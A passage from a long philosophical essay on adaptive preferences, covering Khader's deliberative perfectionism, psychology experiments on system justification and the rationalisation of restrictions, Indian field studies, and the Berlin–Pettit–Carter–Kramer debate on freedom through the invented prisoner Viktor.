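Cudd thinks Khader's argument against autonomy tests has the wrong form. In simplified terms, Khader reasons that it would be harmful or disrespectful to treat people with adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy, and concludes that they do not lack it. But a claim can be true even if acting on it would be harmful, just as a frightened patient can be very ill even if his doctor has good reason not to tell him so.

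This objection does not apply to some of Khader's arguments. Her comparison of the girl and the boy does not depend on how anyone treats them, and neither does her complaint that procedural tests pick out the wrong preferences.

The rest of the dispute depends on what "autonomy" means. In her essay for The Philosopher, Khader says that calling a decision non-autonomous is a moral judgement about whether it deserves respect. If so, reasons for respecting Rekha's decisions bear directly on whether to call them autonomous, and Cudd's objection fails. But moral arguments can show only who should have the say over a decision, which Enoch calls sovereignty. The dangers of paternalism can't show whether Rekha's commitments are really her own. Khader has therefore given good reasons to let Rekha decide about her own meals, but Cudd can still hold that injustice has alienated Rekha from what she would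 otherwise care about.

Cudd also thinks Khader's view makes poor women more dependent on outsiders. She reasons that if their autonomy isn't the problem, they have no skills to develop and will need external help to change their conditions. This seems hasty. The women in Andhra Pradesh who demanded clean water needed the government to install it, but they organised the protest themselves. People who judge their situation well can still lack money or allies, and they can look to one another for both.

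### Deliberating with Rekha

Khader calls her method *deliberative perfectionism*. Perfectionists hold that public institutions may promote a view of what is good for people. In her version, the people concerned help work out what that view requires in their own lives.

The health worker begins with a rough idea of flourishing that includes having enough to eat, and Khader expects people of very different cultures to accept it. Cudd describes this idea as vague and minimal. It gives the health worker a reason to ask questions about Rekha's anaemia, but it is too vague to settle what anyone should do about the anaemia.

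The worker then asks Rekha why she eats as she does and checks for the three mistakes. The worker may have to revise her own ideas, like the woman who thought everyone needed rice. If Rekha is choosing rationally among bad options, Khader says the worker should try to change the options and leave the preference alone.

Suppose instead that Rekha really believes a wife deserves less. Khader thinks Sen, Nussbaum and Superson wrongly assume that such a woman has no sense of her own worth. People who fail to want some things that are good for them still want others. Cudd agrees, but doubts that the theorists Khader criticises had overlooked this. Rekha may accept less food and still put money aside for her daughter's school fees, so the worker can begin by asking whether her daughter should eat last as well. If Rekha values serving the others first but does not value being hungry, she might set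 her own share aside before serving anybody. An official who simply told her to eat first would miss this solution, which does not ask her to give up her idea of a good wife.

Khader's definition also suggests when the worker should stop trying to change Rekha's preferences. If the worker finds that Rekha is living well in an unfamiliar way, there is nothing to correct. If Rekha has enough food and has thought it over with other women, and still refuses to eat more, it is no longer reasonable to believe that she might change her mind. Khader admits that people who don't want to flourish are the difficult cases for her theory. Cudd suggests asking how their preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. Rekha's daughter is learning from her how much a woman should eat, which might be a reason to keep arguing with Rekha, though hardly a reason to force her.

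James Scott would have noticed a weakness in this method. If the health worker also controls who gets food parcels, Rekha has a reason to agree with whatever the worker seems to want, and the deliberation may produce another performance. The worker can reduce this risk by giving out the food regardless of what anyone says, and by checking what Rekha eats months later, when nobody is asking her about it.

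Money alone may not help either. Khader criticises microcredit schemes for calling women empowered because they earn, even if their husbands take the money. Some women suffer more violence at home once they earn more. Cudd replies that this objection holds the woman hostage to how violent men react, and that the answer is to raise her income and reduce the violence. Khader could easily agree, since she values income for what it lets a woman do.

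A harder case is a woman who still prefers a subordinate place after her loan has succeeded. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor Baber's explains this, and turns to theories of *recognition*, the respect that people need from one another. It builds on what Khader calls the self-subordination social recognition paradox, in which a woman may win her community's respect by accepting a low place in it. If Rekha's neighbours admire her for eating last, she would lose their admiration by eating first, and more food would not make up for it. The girls Mill described, who could get affection and social standing only by being submissive, were in much the same position.

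### Women who want to obey

Rekha's health worker assumes that Rekha would be better off if she valued herself more. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood questioned the assumptions behind such judgements. She studied a movement in Cairo in which women from many social classes met in mosques to teach one another scripture and the conduct it required, including modesty and submission to God. She thought that feminists who asked why these women acted against their own interests were assuming that women naturally want to be free of such norms.

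One woman in the movement, Amal, was naturally outgoing. At first she thought it would be hypocritical to act shy. Later she decided that by acting shy she could become shy, as her religion required. Mahmood took examples like this to show that people can exercise *agency* by training themselves to live up to a norm as well as by resisting it. Lemay notes that Mahmood therefore rejects the usual definition of agency as the capacity to reflect on one's values and act on them.

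Unlike the fox, Amal changed her own character knowingly and for a reason. Elster called this character planning and did not object to it. Anyone who still thinks her preference is defective must object to what she wants, as a substantive theorist of autonomy could. Khader would first ask whether shyness damages Amal's basic flourishing, and nothing in the story suggests that it does. The case would be different if Amal's modesty kept her from seeing a doctor.

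The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod wrote *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002) after the American invasion of Afghanistan, when officials were presenting the war as a fight for women's rights. She compares their language with that of British rulers in South Asia, who cited widow burning and child marriage to justify colonial rule. She asks readers to accept that women elsewhere may have "differently structured desires". Abu-Lughod argues that talk of saving people implies that the rescuer is superior, and that it would be better to work with these women and consider one's own responsibility for their situation.

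The historical point is a good reason to distrust governments that take up women's rights just before a war, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about widow-burning. The point about desires resembles Foucault's point about power, and it means that nobody can discredit Amal's desires merely by showing where they came from. But the same is true of a Cairo woman's desire to leave the mosque movement, so the point gives no reason to prefer obedience.

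Lemay reads the two anthropologists as treating any universal standard as imperialism, a view that would undermine the idea of an adaptive preference altogether. She proposes keeping the idea and relying on a weak universalism, a few standards modest enough to apply across cultures. Khader's minimal notion of flourishing is a standard of this kind, and Abu-Lughod's advice seems to need one too. In Rekha's house, the health worker could work with Rekha or with the mother-in-law who thinks Rekha eats too much, and the health worker can't choose between them without some view about hunger.

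## Experiments on women satisfied with lower pay and people who cannot leave

Rekha's health worker can only guess how one woman came to accept her share, but psychologists can compare groups of people in similar positions. Much of their early work on the subject was about women's pay.

For *Relative Deprivation and Working Women* (1982), the psychologist Faye Crosby studied 405 adults aged 25 to 40 in Newton, Massachusetts, a suburb of Boston. Some were housewives, and the rest were men and women with jobs, about half in high-prestige occupations and half in low-prestige ones. The employed women earned less than men in comparable jobs and knew about the pay gap between the sexes, but they were no less satisfied. According to *The Paradox of the Contented Female Worker* (2014), women know and care about this gap, yet individual women are not significantly more dissatisfied than men with their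 own pay. Mueller and Kim's *The contented female worker* (2008) used a 2005 survey of 30 countries and found that in almost all of them, women generally got less from their jobs materially but liked them as much as men did.

Crosby suggested that a woman might be content with low pay because she cares less about money than men do, or because she thinks she deserves less. Either could be an adaptation. For example, she may have lost interest in money because she had no chance of earning much.

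A woman may also be satisfied with lower pay because she cannot detect unfair pay by comparing herself with individual men. Suppose Ruth earns $40,000 and the man at the next desk earns $46,000. He has been there two years longer and has a better degree, so the difference may be fair. Every other man she compares herself with also has something in his favour. Only someone who saw the whole payroll could tell that women with the same experience and degrees earn less. Ruth can then be angry about women's pay and calm about her own without having adapted her preferences, since she would still rather have $46,000.

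John Jost, a psychologist then at Stanford, studied what women think they deserve. According to Stanford GSB (1998), he wanted to know whether feminism had changed a pattern from the 1970s and 1980s, when experiments suggested that women paid themselves less than men did. In Jost (1997), *An Experimental Replication of the Depressed-Entitlement Effect Among Women*, 64 women and 68 men at university each wrote an essay. The women still paid themselves less for their essays than the men did, though judges who did not know who had written each one saw no difference in quality.

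Nobody in the experiment stopped the women from asking for more, so whatever held them back was something they brought with them. That fits Mill's account of training better than it fits the fox. Jost thought that members of disadvantaged groups absorb the ideas that justify their disadvantage. But a woman who has always earned less may just think the going rate is lower. In an experiment that Brenda Major, Dean McFarlin and Diana Gagnon published in 1984, women also paid themselves less than men, but the difference disappeared when participants knew what others had paid themselves. This suggests that some of the women didn't know the going rate and had no settled belief that they were worth less. Outside the laboratory the going rate is harder to learn, since many of the people whose pay a woman knows are other women.

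The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an index of repeated studies, lists no attempt to repeat Jost's experiment. It includes the correct caveat that this doesn't count against the finding. Jost's experiment itself repeated earlier ones.

### Telling people that they cannot leave

Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay came closer to testing Elster's idea in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010), because they changed what people believed about their options. In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, half of a group of 28 Canadian women read that leaving Canada would become easier in the next few years, and the other half read that it would become harder. All of them then read about gender inequality in Canada, including a claim that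 men's starting salaries were 20% higher. The women who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the country's system for the inequality.

These women seem to have thought better of the place they could not leave, even on a subject unrelated to emigration. This differs from the fox in the fable, who only thinks less of the grapes he cannot reach.

An experiment with 14 women in each group can reliably detect only a very large effect, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. Of two further experiments by the same researchers, one gave evidence that the women's reaction was motivated, that is, they defended the system because they needed to. The other found a similar effect when the system was the participants' own university. But reading a paragraph about future emigration rules is very different from being unable to leave a husband.

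An older finding was that people sometimes want an option more when they lose it, like Elster's people who prefer London when they live in Paris. Psychologists call this *reactance*. In a well-known experiment from 1966, participants rated a record as more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, noticed that these participants could still buy the record. They proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they still have some chance of avoiding it.

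They tested this first on 76 undergraduates, who all read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those who thought it was only likely liked them less. These differences appeared only among students who drove often, as one would expect if people rationalise only what affects them.

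The statistical evidence for each comparison was thin (p = .04 for the certain law and .06 for the likely one), but the second experiment was larger and better designed. It tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. People who hear that a law is certain might infer that everybody thinks it is a good law, so the researchers told half the participants that the ban was for India. If people were only making that inference, a certain ban should make them think worse of phoning at the wheel whichever country imposed it. But the certainty of the ban made no significant difference to those who read about India. Americans who expected a certain ban at home said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, and those who expected an uncertain one said it mattered more.

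This is what Elster's causal hypothesis predicts, including the loss of interest in the forbidden thing itself. Participants who read that there was a reasonable chance of officials voting against the ban resisted it about as much as those who read that the chance was quite small. If this holds generally, people adapt only when they lack even a slim hope, a condition Elster did not state. A slaveholder who wants contented slaves would then have to convince them that nobody ever gets away.

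Laurin and colleagues apply this to the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East. People rationalise what a regime does while it seems permanent. When a similar regime falls, their own no longer seems permanent, and they begin to resent it. In Kuran's model such people have hated the regime all along, whereas in this account many of them begin to hate it only when it looks weak.

The researchers add two cautions. Some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, such as a government announcement that it will arrange all marriages. And what matters may be whether a restriction *feels* certain, not whether it is. The second caution makes the theory harder to test outside a laboratory. Douglass planned his escape even though the law gave him no way out. Saying that slavery did not feel inescapable to him explains nothing if our only evidence is that he resisted.

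Laurin, Kay and colleagues later found, in *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), that attention matters too. People reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. This fits Douglass's time in the shipyard, when he was too busy to think about freedom.

### The week a rule takes effect

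A restriction should feel most certain once it is in force. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested this outside the laboratory by surveying people just before and just after three political changes.

San Francisco had banned the sale of plastic water bottles. Laurin surveyed 29 residents shortly before the ban took effect and 50 others in the following week, and the second group viewed the ban more favourably. Because the samples were small and made up of different people, she treated the study as preliminary.

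The next change was Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 127 smokers who had already estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places answered a follow-up survey two days before the ban, and another 121 answered it two days after. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), those who answered before the ban gave much the same estimate as they had the first time, while those who answered after it said they had smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories to make the law seem like less of a loss. But smokers may also have been embarrassed to tell a researcher how much they used to do something that had just become illegal, so some of the change may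 not reflect what they remembered.

Laurin preregistered her last study, publishing the design and analysis plan in advance. She surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, again in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration, and again in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate, those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration, and those who said they had learned nothing new about him. It was larger among people to whom his presidency had come to feel more real.

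Since these people had not learned that Trump was better than they thought, the study is good evidence that some approval comes merely from an outcome being settled. But it covers only three days, so it cannot show whether anyone was still more positive a year later. Nor does "more positive" mean content, since a woman who went from detesting the new president to strongly disliking him would count towards the result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes Laurin's reminder that people often intensely dislike the status quo.

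### Do the worst off defend the system most?

Laurin's experiments come out of *system justification theory*, which Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. Jost recalls in *A quarter century of system justification theory* (2019) that they wanted to explain why members of disadvantaged groups accept negative stereotypes of themselves. According to the theory, people are motivated to think well of themselves, of their own group, and of the social system they live in. These three motives agree for a rich man, who can believe that the system is fair and that he and people like him deserve what they have, but they conflict for a poor man, because a fair system would mean that he and people like him deserve to be poor.

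The theory predicts that, under some conditions, poor people will defend the system more than rich people do. The reasoning is that poor people feel a tension that rich people don't, and one way to relieve it is to insist that the system is fair. Psychologists call this prediction the status–legitimacy hypothesis, or the strong version of the theory. Laurin was referring to it when she said of the emigration study that the poor might be "the ones that are the most motivated to defend that system".

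Invented ratings of how fair a society is, out of ten, show why the strong version matters.

| | Rich people | Poor people |
|---|---|---|
| People judge only by their own interests | 7 | 3 |
| Everyone also wants to believe the system is fair | 8 | 5 |
| The strong version | 8 | 9 |

In the second row, the poor rationalise, but a 5 could also come from pride in their country or hope of becoming rich. A 9 would be much harder to explain without a separate need to justify the system. That is why some critics treat the strong version as the theory's "litmus test", as *The New State That We Are Building* reports.

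Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested whether lower-status people are more likely to regard the social system as legitimate, using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in all. On average, they were usually less likely to do so, or there was practically no difference. The theory also implies that the effect should be stronger where there is more inequality or where people have more civil liberties. If people are free to object and don't, going along with their own disadvantage should trouble them more. The evidence that either condition strengthened the effect was weak, absent or contrary.

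Surveys of this sort were not designed to test the theory, so Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in society thought it more legitimate. Of eight conditions that might reverse this relationship, such as low self-esteem or a belief that the hierarchy is stable, some weakened it but none reversed it.

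One study, using a survey of 48,802 people in 28 nations, had seemed to support the strong version, at least in very unequal countries. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025) plotted the same data in detail in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis*. They found that even where inequality was high, people of higher status often defended the system more than people of lower status did. Inequality did sometimes narrow this gap, so the poor may give an unequal society more credit than their interests would suggest, which would put them in the second row of the table.

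The strong version therefore looks false as a general claim. This counts against the view that oppressed people usually come to approve of their oppression. It also supports Scott's rejection of the thick theory of false consciousness, which the strong version resembles, although people may hide either approval or disapproval when they answer a questionnaire.

Surveys that find poor people more critical of the system do not refute Laurin. She chose at random which people to tell that they were stuck, so the two groups had the same interests on average and differed only in what they had read. In a survey, poor people may feel more stuck than rich people, but they also have more to complain about. Being stuck could make everyone somewhat less critical of the system while the poor remained its harshest critics.

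Some evidence still supports Jost. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups* reports data from 715,721 online participants in 14 nations. Members of disadvantaged groups tended to favour the advantaged group on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words or pictures together. But people can associate a group with good things without thinking that it deserves its position. A woman who links men with careers faster than she links women with careers may only have noticed that more men have them.

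Critics of the theory, Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), argue in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)* that disadvantaged people can support a system for ordinary reasons connected with their groups. They may identify with the whole nation, or think that their own group will one day do better under the same rules. Scott made a similar exception for the bride who expects to have daughters-in-law. In the 30-country study, poor people who believed that one could rise in society did rate it as more legitimate.

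If Jost is right, the members of a disadvantaged group who care least about the group should defend the system most, because loyalty to the group gets in the way. On the rival account, those who care most should generally defend it most, so long as the hierarchy seems stable and legitimate and the group isn't organised around opposing it. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 papers with 395,855 participants. In low-status groups, the overall relationship between identifying with the group and defending the system was almost exactly zero. It became positive where status differences were stable or legitimate, as the critics had predicted. The studies are mostly correlational, and several of the researchers had helped to develop the rival account, so it would be useful for a neutral team to replicate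 the result.

The theory also holds that believing in the system comforts people. Bahamondes (2026) examines how such beliefs soften the effect of discrimination on well-being among women and the indigenous Mapuche in Chile, and whether they do so most when they concern the particular injustice a group faces. For example, believing that relations between the sexes are fair might make a woman feel better, while a general faith in the economy would not. If so, her contentment would be real, but it could hardly be evidence that those relations are fair, because it would depend on her believing so.

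The mechanism is also in doubt. Elster compared the fox's change of mind to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, and the strong version relies on the same process. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an attempt by many laboratories to repeat a 1983 experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that students who feel they chose to write such an essay will come to agree with it more than students who were told to, because they can't excuse themselves by saying they had no choice. The replication did not find this difference. *When replication fails* (2024) discusses possible reasons, including that the students may not have felt much choice, and concludes that there are substantial concerns about experiments of this type.

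The fox's case is different because he did nothing he needs to excuse. The failure therefore casts more doubt on the explanation of why people adapt than on the evidence that they do. Laurin's results also don't depend on essays.

### When the options change

If deprived people have adapted to having few options, their preferences should change when they get more. Khader's definition includes a version of this prediction, since it requires us to believe that the person might change her preference in better conditions. Laboratory experiments are too short to test the prediction, but two studies in India come closer.

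A 1993 Indian law reserved the leadership of randomly chosen village councils for women. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo, Rohini Pande and Petia Topalova (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. Parents generally had lower ambitions for their daughters than for their sons, and girls had lower ambitions than boys. In villages assigned a woman leader for two election cycles, the gap in ambition was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in villages that had never had a reserved post. The gap in how much schooling boys and girls received disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework.

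Women leaders were assigned to villages at random, so villages with and without them should otherwise have been alike. Schooling changed too, so the girls were probably not just saying what they thought a researcher wanted to hear.

It is less clear that anyone's adaptation was reversed. Girls of eleven may never have formed the low ambitions that girls elsewhere had, which would show only that such ambitions can be prevented. The parents are better evidence of reversal, since they had grown up under the old arrangement and still came to want more for their daughters. But the study doesn't show whether a mother of forty began to want a different life for herself.

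The researchers found no evidence that young women's opportunities in the labour market had improved, and concluded that the leaders mainly served as role models. Elster's test for adaptation is whether a person is free to do otherwise *and knows it*. The quota seems to have mostly affected the girls' knowledge, by letting them see women lead. Baber would say that some of the girls had always wanted more and now thought it worthwhile to say so.

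Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied the arrival of cable television in Indian villages. They surveyed the same women repeatedly between 2001 and 2003, while some villages were getting cable, and compared the changes there with changes elsewhere. After cable came, women said that fewer situations justified a husband in beating his wife. They were also less likely to prefer sons, had more say in their households, and had fewer children.

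Villages did not get cable at random, so those that got it may have been changing in other ways. Jensen and Oster argue that attitudes in those villages had not already been changing faster than elsewhere. Women might also have learned from television which views city people consider respectable and repeated them to the interviewer, but that would not easily explain why they had fewer children. Women's opinions of beating also don't show whether their husbands hit them less.

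Cable television gave these women no refuge or income, but like the village leaders, it showed them women living differently, and attitudes that had looked like settled custom changed within a year or two. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that oppression deforms people's desires deeply and permanently. The change is easier to explain if many of the women had never heard of an alternative, or had taken a question about beating to be about local rules, as Baber suspects.

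The new attitudes are not necessarily the true ones. Television also trains people, and nobody has taken the cable away to see whether these attitudes would last, as Elster's test would require. Laurin's results raise the same doubt about the quotas, since people may approve of women leaders partly because the law gives them no choice. This doubt applies equally to the earlier attitudes, so it gives no reason to go back to them. A reformer who cares about the girls' happiness as well as their freedom has a more practical worry, which is that the girls now want careers their villages could not yet offer. The people in Elster's valley were in the same position while the bridge was open.

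## Berlin and Pettit on the prisoner who comes to want his cell

In an invented example, a dictator jails a man named Viktor without trial. At first Viktor hates his cell. Ten years later he has his books, a window over the yard and a routine he enjoys, and he would stay if the guard opened the door. His contentment is sincere and harms nobody. Most people would still say that he isn't free, but a well-known definition of freedom implies that he is.

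### The door he no longer wants to open

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a free man as one who is not hindered from doing what he has a will to do. John Bramhall, a bishop who disputed with him about free will, raised the case of a man deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that somebody has shut the door of the court. Pettit's lecture *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (2009) quotes Hobbes's answer that "it is no impediment to him that the door is shut" until he wants to play. By the same reasoning, the prisoner Viktor became free on the day he stopped wanting to leave.

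Hobbes was right that a man who had already decided to stay at home can't blame the shut door for the fact that he didn't play. John Locke described a similar case in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Somebody carries a sleeping man into a room where there is a person he longs to see, and locks them in. He wakes up and is glad to stay. Locke thought that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he wanted to. Carter (2013), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, distinguishes *acting freely*, which depends on a person's reasons for what he does, from the *freedom to act*, which depends on what other people have left open to him. Hobbes's answer is plausible only for acting freely.

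In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), revised from a 1958 lecture, Isaiah Berlin argues against defining freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. If that were freedom, he writes, "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes, and I am made free." By that definition, a tyrant who conditioned his subjects into giving up their wishes would have liberated them, but Berlin thinks he would have created the exact opposite of political freedom. Berlin had used the definition himself in the first version of the lecture, and he also finds it in Mill, who writes in *On Liberty* that liberty "consists in doing what one desires". The definition suits Mill badly, because it would count a wife as free if her whole education had taught her to submit willingly.

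Pettit turned the objection into a formal argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). With Viktor's two options in place of letters, its six steps run roughly as follows:

1. Suppose, with Hobbes, that a person is free in a choice if nobody obstructs the option he prefers.
2. Then Viktor is unfree if he prefers to leave, since the guard would stop him.
3. But he would be free if he preferred to stay.
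4. So he can make himself free, without any change in what the guard would do, by coming to prefer his cell.
5. But that is absurd. Nobody becomes free just by adapting his preferences to what others will let him do.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Steps 2 to 4 follow from the first, so a defender of Hobbes has to reject step 5 or amend step 1.

Some people would reject step 5. The Stoic Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that a man who wants only what is in his own power has no master. Rousseau said that the truly free man desires what he is able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) allows that one could accept that the contented slave is free, and cites John Macmurray as a philosopher who thought people could become freer by desiring less. Berlin grants that self-denial may bring serenity and spiritual strength, but he compares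 it to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off, and calls the doctrine a "sublime" form of sour grapes.

It is hard to prove that the Stoics are misusing the word "freedom". But if they are right, the dictator owes Viktor no further freedom, and he could free his other prisoners by drugging their food. Anyone who accepts this needs another word for what Viktor would gain from an open door, which is what people demand when they campaign to free political prisoners. It seems better to call that freedom and to call the Stoic's achievement peace of mind.

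The other option is to amend step 1 so that adapted preferences don't count. Viktor would then still be unfree, because the cell produced his wish to stay. But the amendment runs into trouble with Hugo, a monk who knew the city well before he chose his monastery and has never wanted to leave. One night the abbot locks the only gate, keeps the key and tells nobody. Hugo's wish to stay is not an adaptation to the lock, so the amended definition makes him free and Viktor unfree, although neither can get out. It would also count a prisoner as free if he had deliberately trained himself to love his cell, as one of Elster's character planners might, since he has not adapted blindly.

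Berlin concludes that freedom depends on which doors are open, including doors that nobody wants to go through. This avoids the problem only if a person's wants don't affect how much freedom he has. But in a note to the lecture, Berlin says that the amount depends partly on how important the open options are in the person's plan of life. Viktor no longer plans to do anything outside, so the door that matters most to other people hardly matters in his plan, and he seems to have recovered much of his freedom by adapting. Berlin also counts how much society in general values the options, which would help avoid this result, but he doesn't explain how to weigh the two factors against each other.

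### The doorkeeper's favour

Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. Suppose every door is open, but only because a doorkeeper likes you. He could shut any of them whenever he wished, and nobody could punish him. Berlin's account implies that you are free. Pettit replies that you could then have become free by flattering the doorkeeper. He thinks it absurd that anyone could liberate himself "by toadying and fawning and placating", just as it was absurd that Viktor could do it by learning to like his cell. The two arguments have the same steps, except that here you change the doorkeeper's attitude instead of your own wants.

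Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband adores her and lets her have her way in most things. Under the law of the time he could stop whenever he liked, so she depends on his will however she uses the latitude he gives her. Pettit notes that this remains true even if the man doesn't want to be anyone's master. Pettit quotes Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer, on people who depend on another's "indulgence" or "accidental mildness". He concludes that a person is free only if nobody has such power over them, and he calls this freedom as non-domination.

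His lecture also puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Suppose the guard would stop 98% of attempts to leave and would never stop anyone staying. For Hobbes, freedom depends on the chance that someone will obstruct the option a person actually takes. When Viktor was sure to try the door, that chance was 98%, and now that he is sure to stay, it is zero. For Berlin, the chance of interference must be low for each option, whichever one the person takes, and for leaving it is still 98%.

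In the version of the valley where the landlord is kind, he would turn away 1% of Ana's visitors while he likes her and 90% if he came to dislike her. Berlin would judge her freedom by the 1%, because the landlord does in fact like her. Pettit requires both figures to be low. Flattery can make the landlord likelier to stay friendly, but only something like a secure lease would reduce the 90%.

| | Non-frustration (Hobbes) | Non-interference (Berlin) | Non-domination (Pettit) |
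|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor in his first year, wanting to leave | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Viktor now, wanting to stay | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Ana, while the landlord lets her see anyone she likes | Free | Free | Unfree |
| A convict who wants to leave a prison run under fair laws that citizens control | Unfree | Unfree | Not dominated |

The last row is awkward for Pettit. He holds that laws that come from legitimate democratic procedures and follow citizens' avowed interests do not dominate people. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, points out that Pettit therefore denies that a prisoner is a paradigm of an unfree person, though most people would say he is. Pettit can reply that the convict has lost choices without becoming subject to anybody's whim, which is a different and lesser complaint than Viktor's. That may be true, but the convict would not describe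 himself as free.

The parallel between the two arguments isn't exact either. A prisoner who charms the guard into unlocking the door can walk out, whereas the guard would still stop Viktor after he adapts. It isn't absurd to say that the charming prisoner has more freedom than before, even if he got it in a humiliating way and may lose it tomorrow. Pettit's argument shows that winning a doorkeeper's favour doesn't make a person *as* free as someone who has no doorkeeper. Defenders of freedom as non-interference can accept that, as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer do.

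### Ana's Sunday visitor

Carter and Kramer defend a version of non-interference that they call pure negative freedom. On this view a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible for her, and what she wants makes no difference. Joseph Goebbels remarked that anyone was free to write what he liked as long as he was not afraid of the concentration camp. Carter answers that the frightened and the fearless were equally free to write, up to the moment of arrest, but that neither was free both to write and to walk down the road unharmed a day later.

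He uses this to distinguish particular freedoms from a person's overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of actions open to her. If P can do only one of x, y and z, he has three possible sets of actions, while Q, who can do them in any combination, has seven. Each set counts for less the more likely it is that somebody would prevent it.

Suppose this week Ana can be rude or polite to her landlord, and can have her sister to stay on Sunday or spend it alone. If she is polite, there is a 5% chance that the landlord would turn her sister away, and if she is rude, the chance is 80%. He won't interfere if she spends Sunday alone.

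| | Chance that he would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Polite, sister visits | 5% |
| Polite, Sunday alone | 0% |
| Rude, sister visits | 80% |
| Rude, Sunday alone | 0% |

A woman who owned her cottage would have all four combinations, while Ana can expect to lose 0.85 of one, which leaves her about 3.15. Carter's full measure covers every set of actions open to a person, which nobody could list, so in practice we would have to estimate it. Ana has less freedom than the owner even if she is polite all her life and her sister comes every Sunday. Flattery doesn't liberate her, because although it gets her sister through the gate, it can't give Ana the combination in which she is rude and her sister comes anyway. Contentment would not change the result either, because the table doesn't include her feelings.

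This is a good reply to Pettit's charge that non-interference cannot explain why a well-treated slave is unfree. Pettit answers that it explains too little, because it makes her unfreedom depend on how likely her master is to interfere. Suppose the landlord is so sweet-tempered that he would let the sister in even if Ana threw a plate at him. All four figures fall to about zero, and Ana is as free as the woman who owns her home. Pettit thinks Ana is still unfree, because only her landlord's goodwill protects her. In his view, a slave is unfree however unlikely the master is to interfere.

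Kramer accepts the consequence. He imagines a gentle giant, stronger and cleverer than all his neighbours put together, who could rule them if he chose but finds the idea repugnant and lives quietly in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours are no less free because he is there, so long as there is almost no chance that he will change. Pettit would say that he dominates them. (The philosopher Robert Sparrow has since brought Pettit's view to bear on a benevolent AI.)

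Kramer's judgement about the giant has some support. If a mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then the strongest twenty people in any village dominate everyone else, since together they could lock up whomever they liked. Pettit can reply that the law would punish them, but the law works only while most people are disposed to uphold it. So a person's security always depends to some extent on other people's goodwill, and non-domination has to be a matter of degree, or nobody has ever been free. Pettit's view also has some support, because it fits an important difference between Ana and the woman who owns her own home. If the owner's sister is turned away, the owner can complain that somebody has wronged her, whereas Ana can only hope that the landlord relents.

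The two views seldom differ about real masters. William Freeland never struck Frederick Douglass, but he was only hiring him, and Douglass's owner could end the arrangement at any time. Kind masters also went bankrupt, or died and left their slaves to heirs, so the chance of interference over a slave's lifetime was never near zero. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter says that he and Kramer were disputing what freedom means and did not oppose the political reforms that Pettit's side wanted. The two views would lead to different advice about Ana only if improving the landlord's temper were as reliable as giving her a lease.

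Goldwater thinks that Carter and Kramer conceded too much when they allowed that a slave might suffer no actual interference. He argues that a prison wall interferes with a prisoner all day, even when he sits still, because otherwise he could free himself by not moving. In the same way, a slave cannot have a non-interfering master, just as a prisoner cannot have a non-interfering cell. Goldwater compares the wall to glass, which is actually fragile even when nothing is breaking it.

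The comparison works for Viktor, who would hit the wall if he tried to leave, and for a slave whose master would send men after her if she ran. It fails for a master who would let her go, because the wall is an obstacle by being disposed to stop anyone who tries to leave, and he lacks that disposition. He still has the power to stop her, but whether that power makes her unfree is the original question, so Goldwater's argument doesn't settle it.

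### How Viktor came to want it

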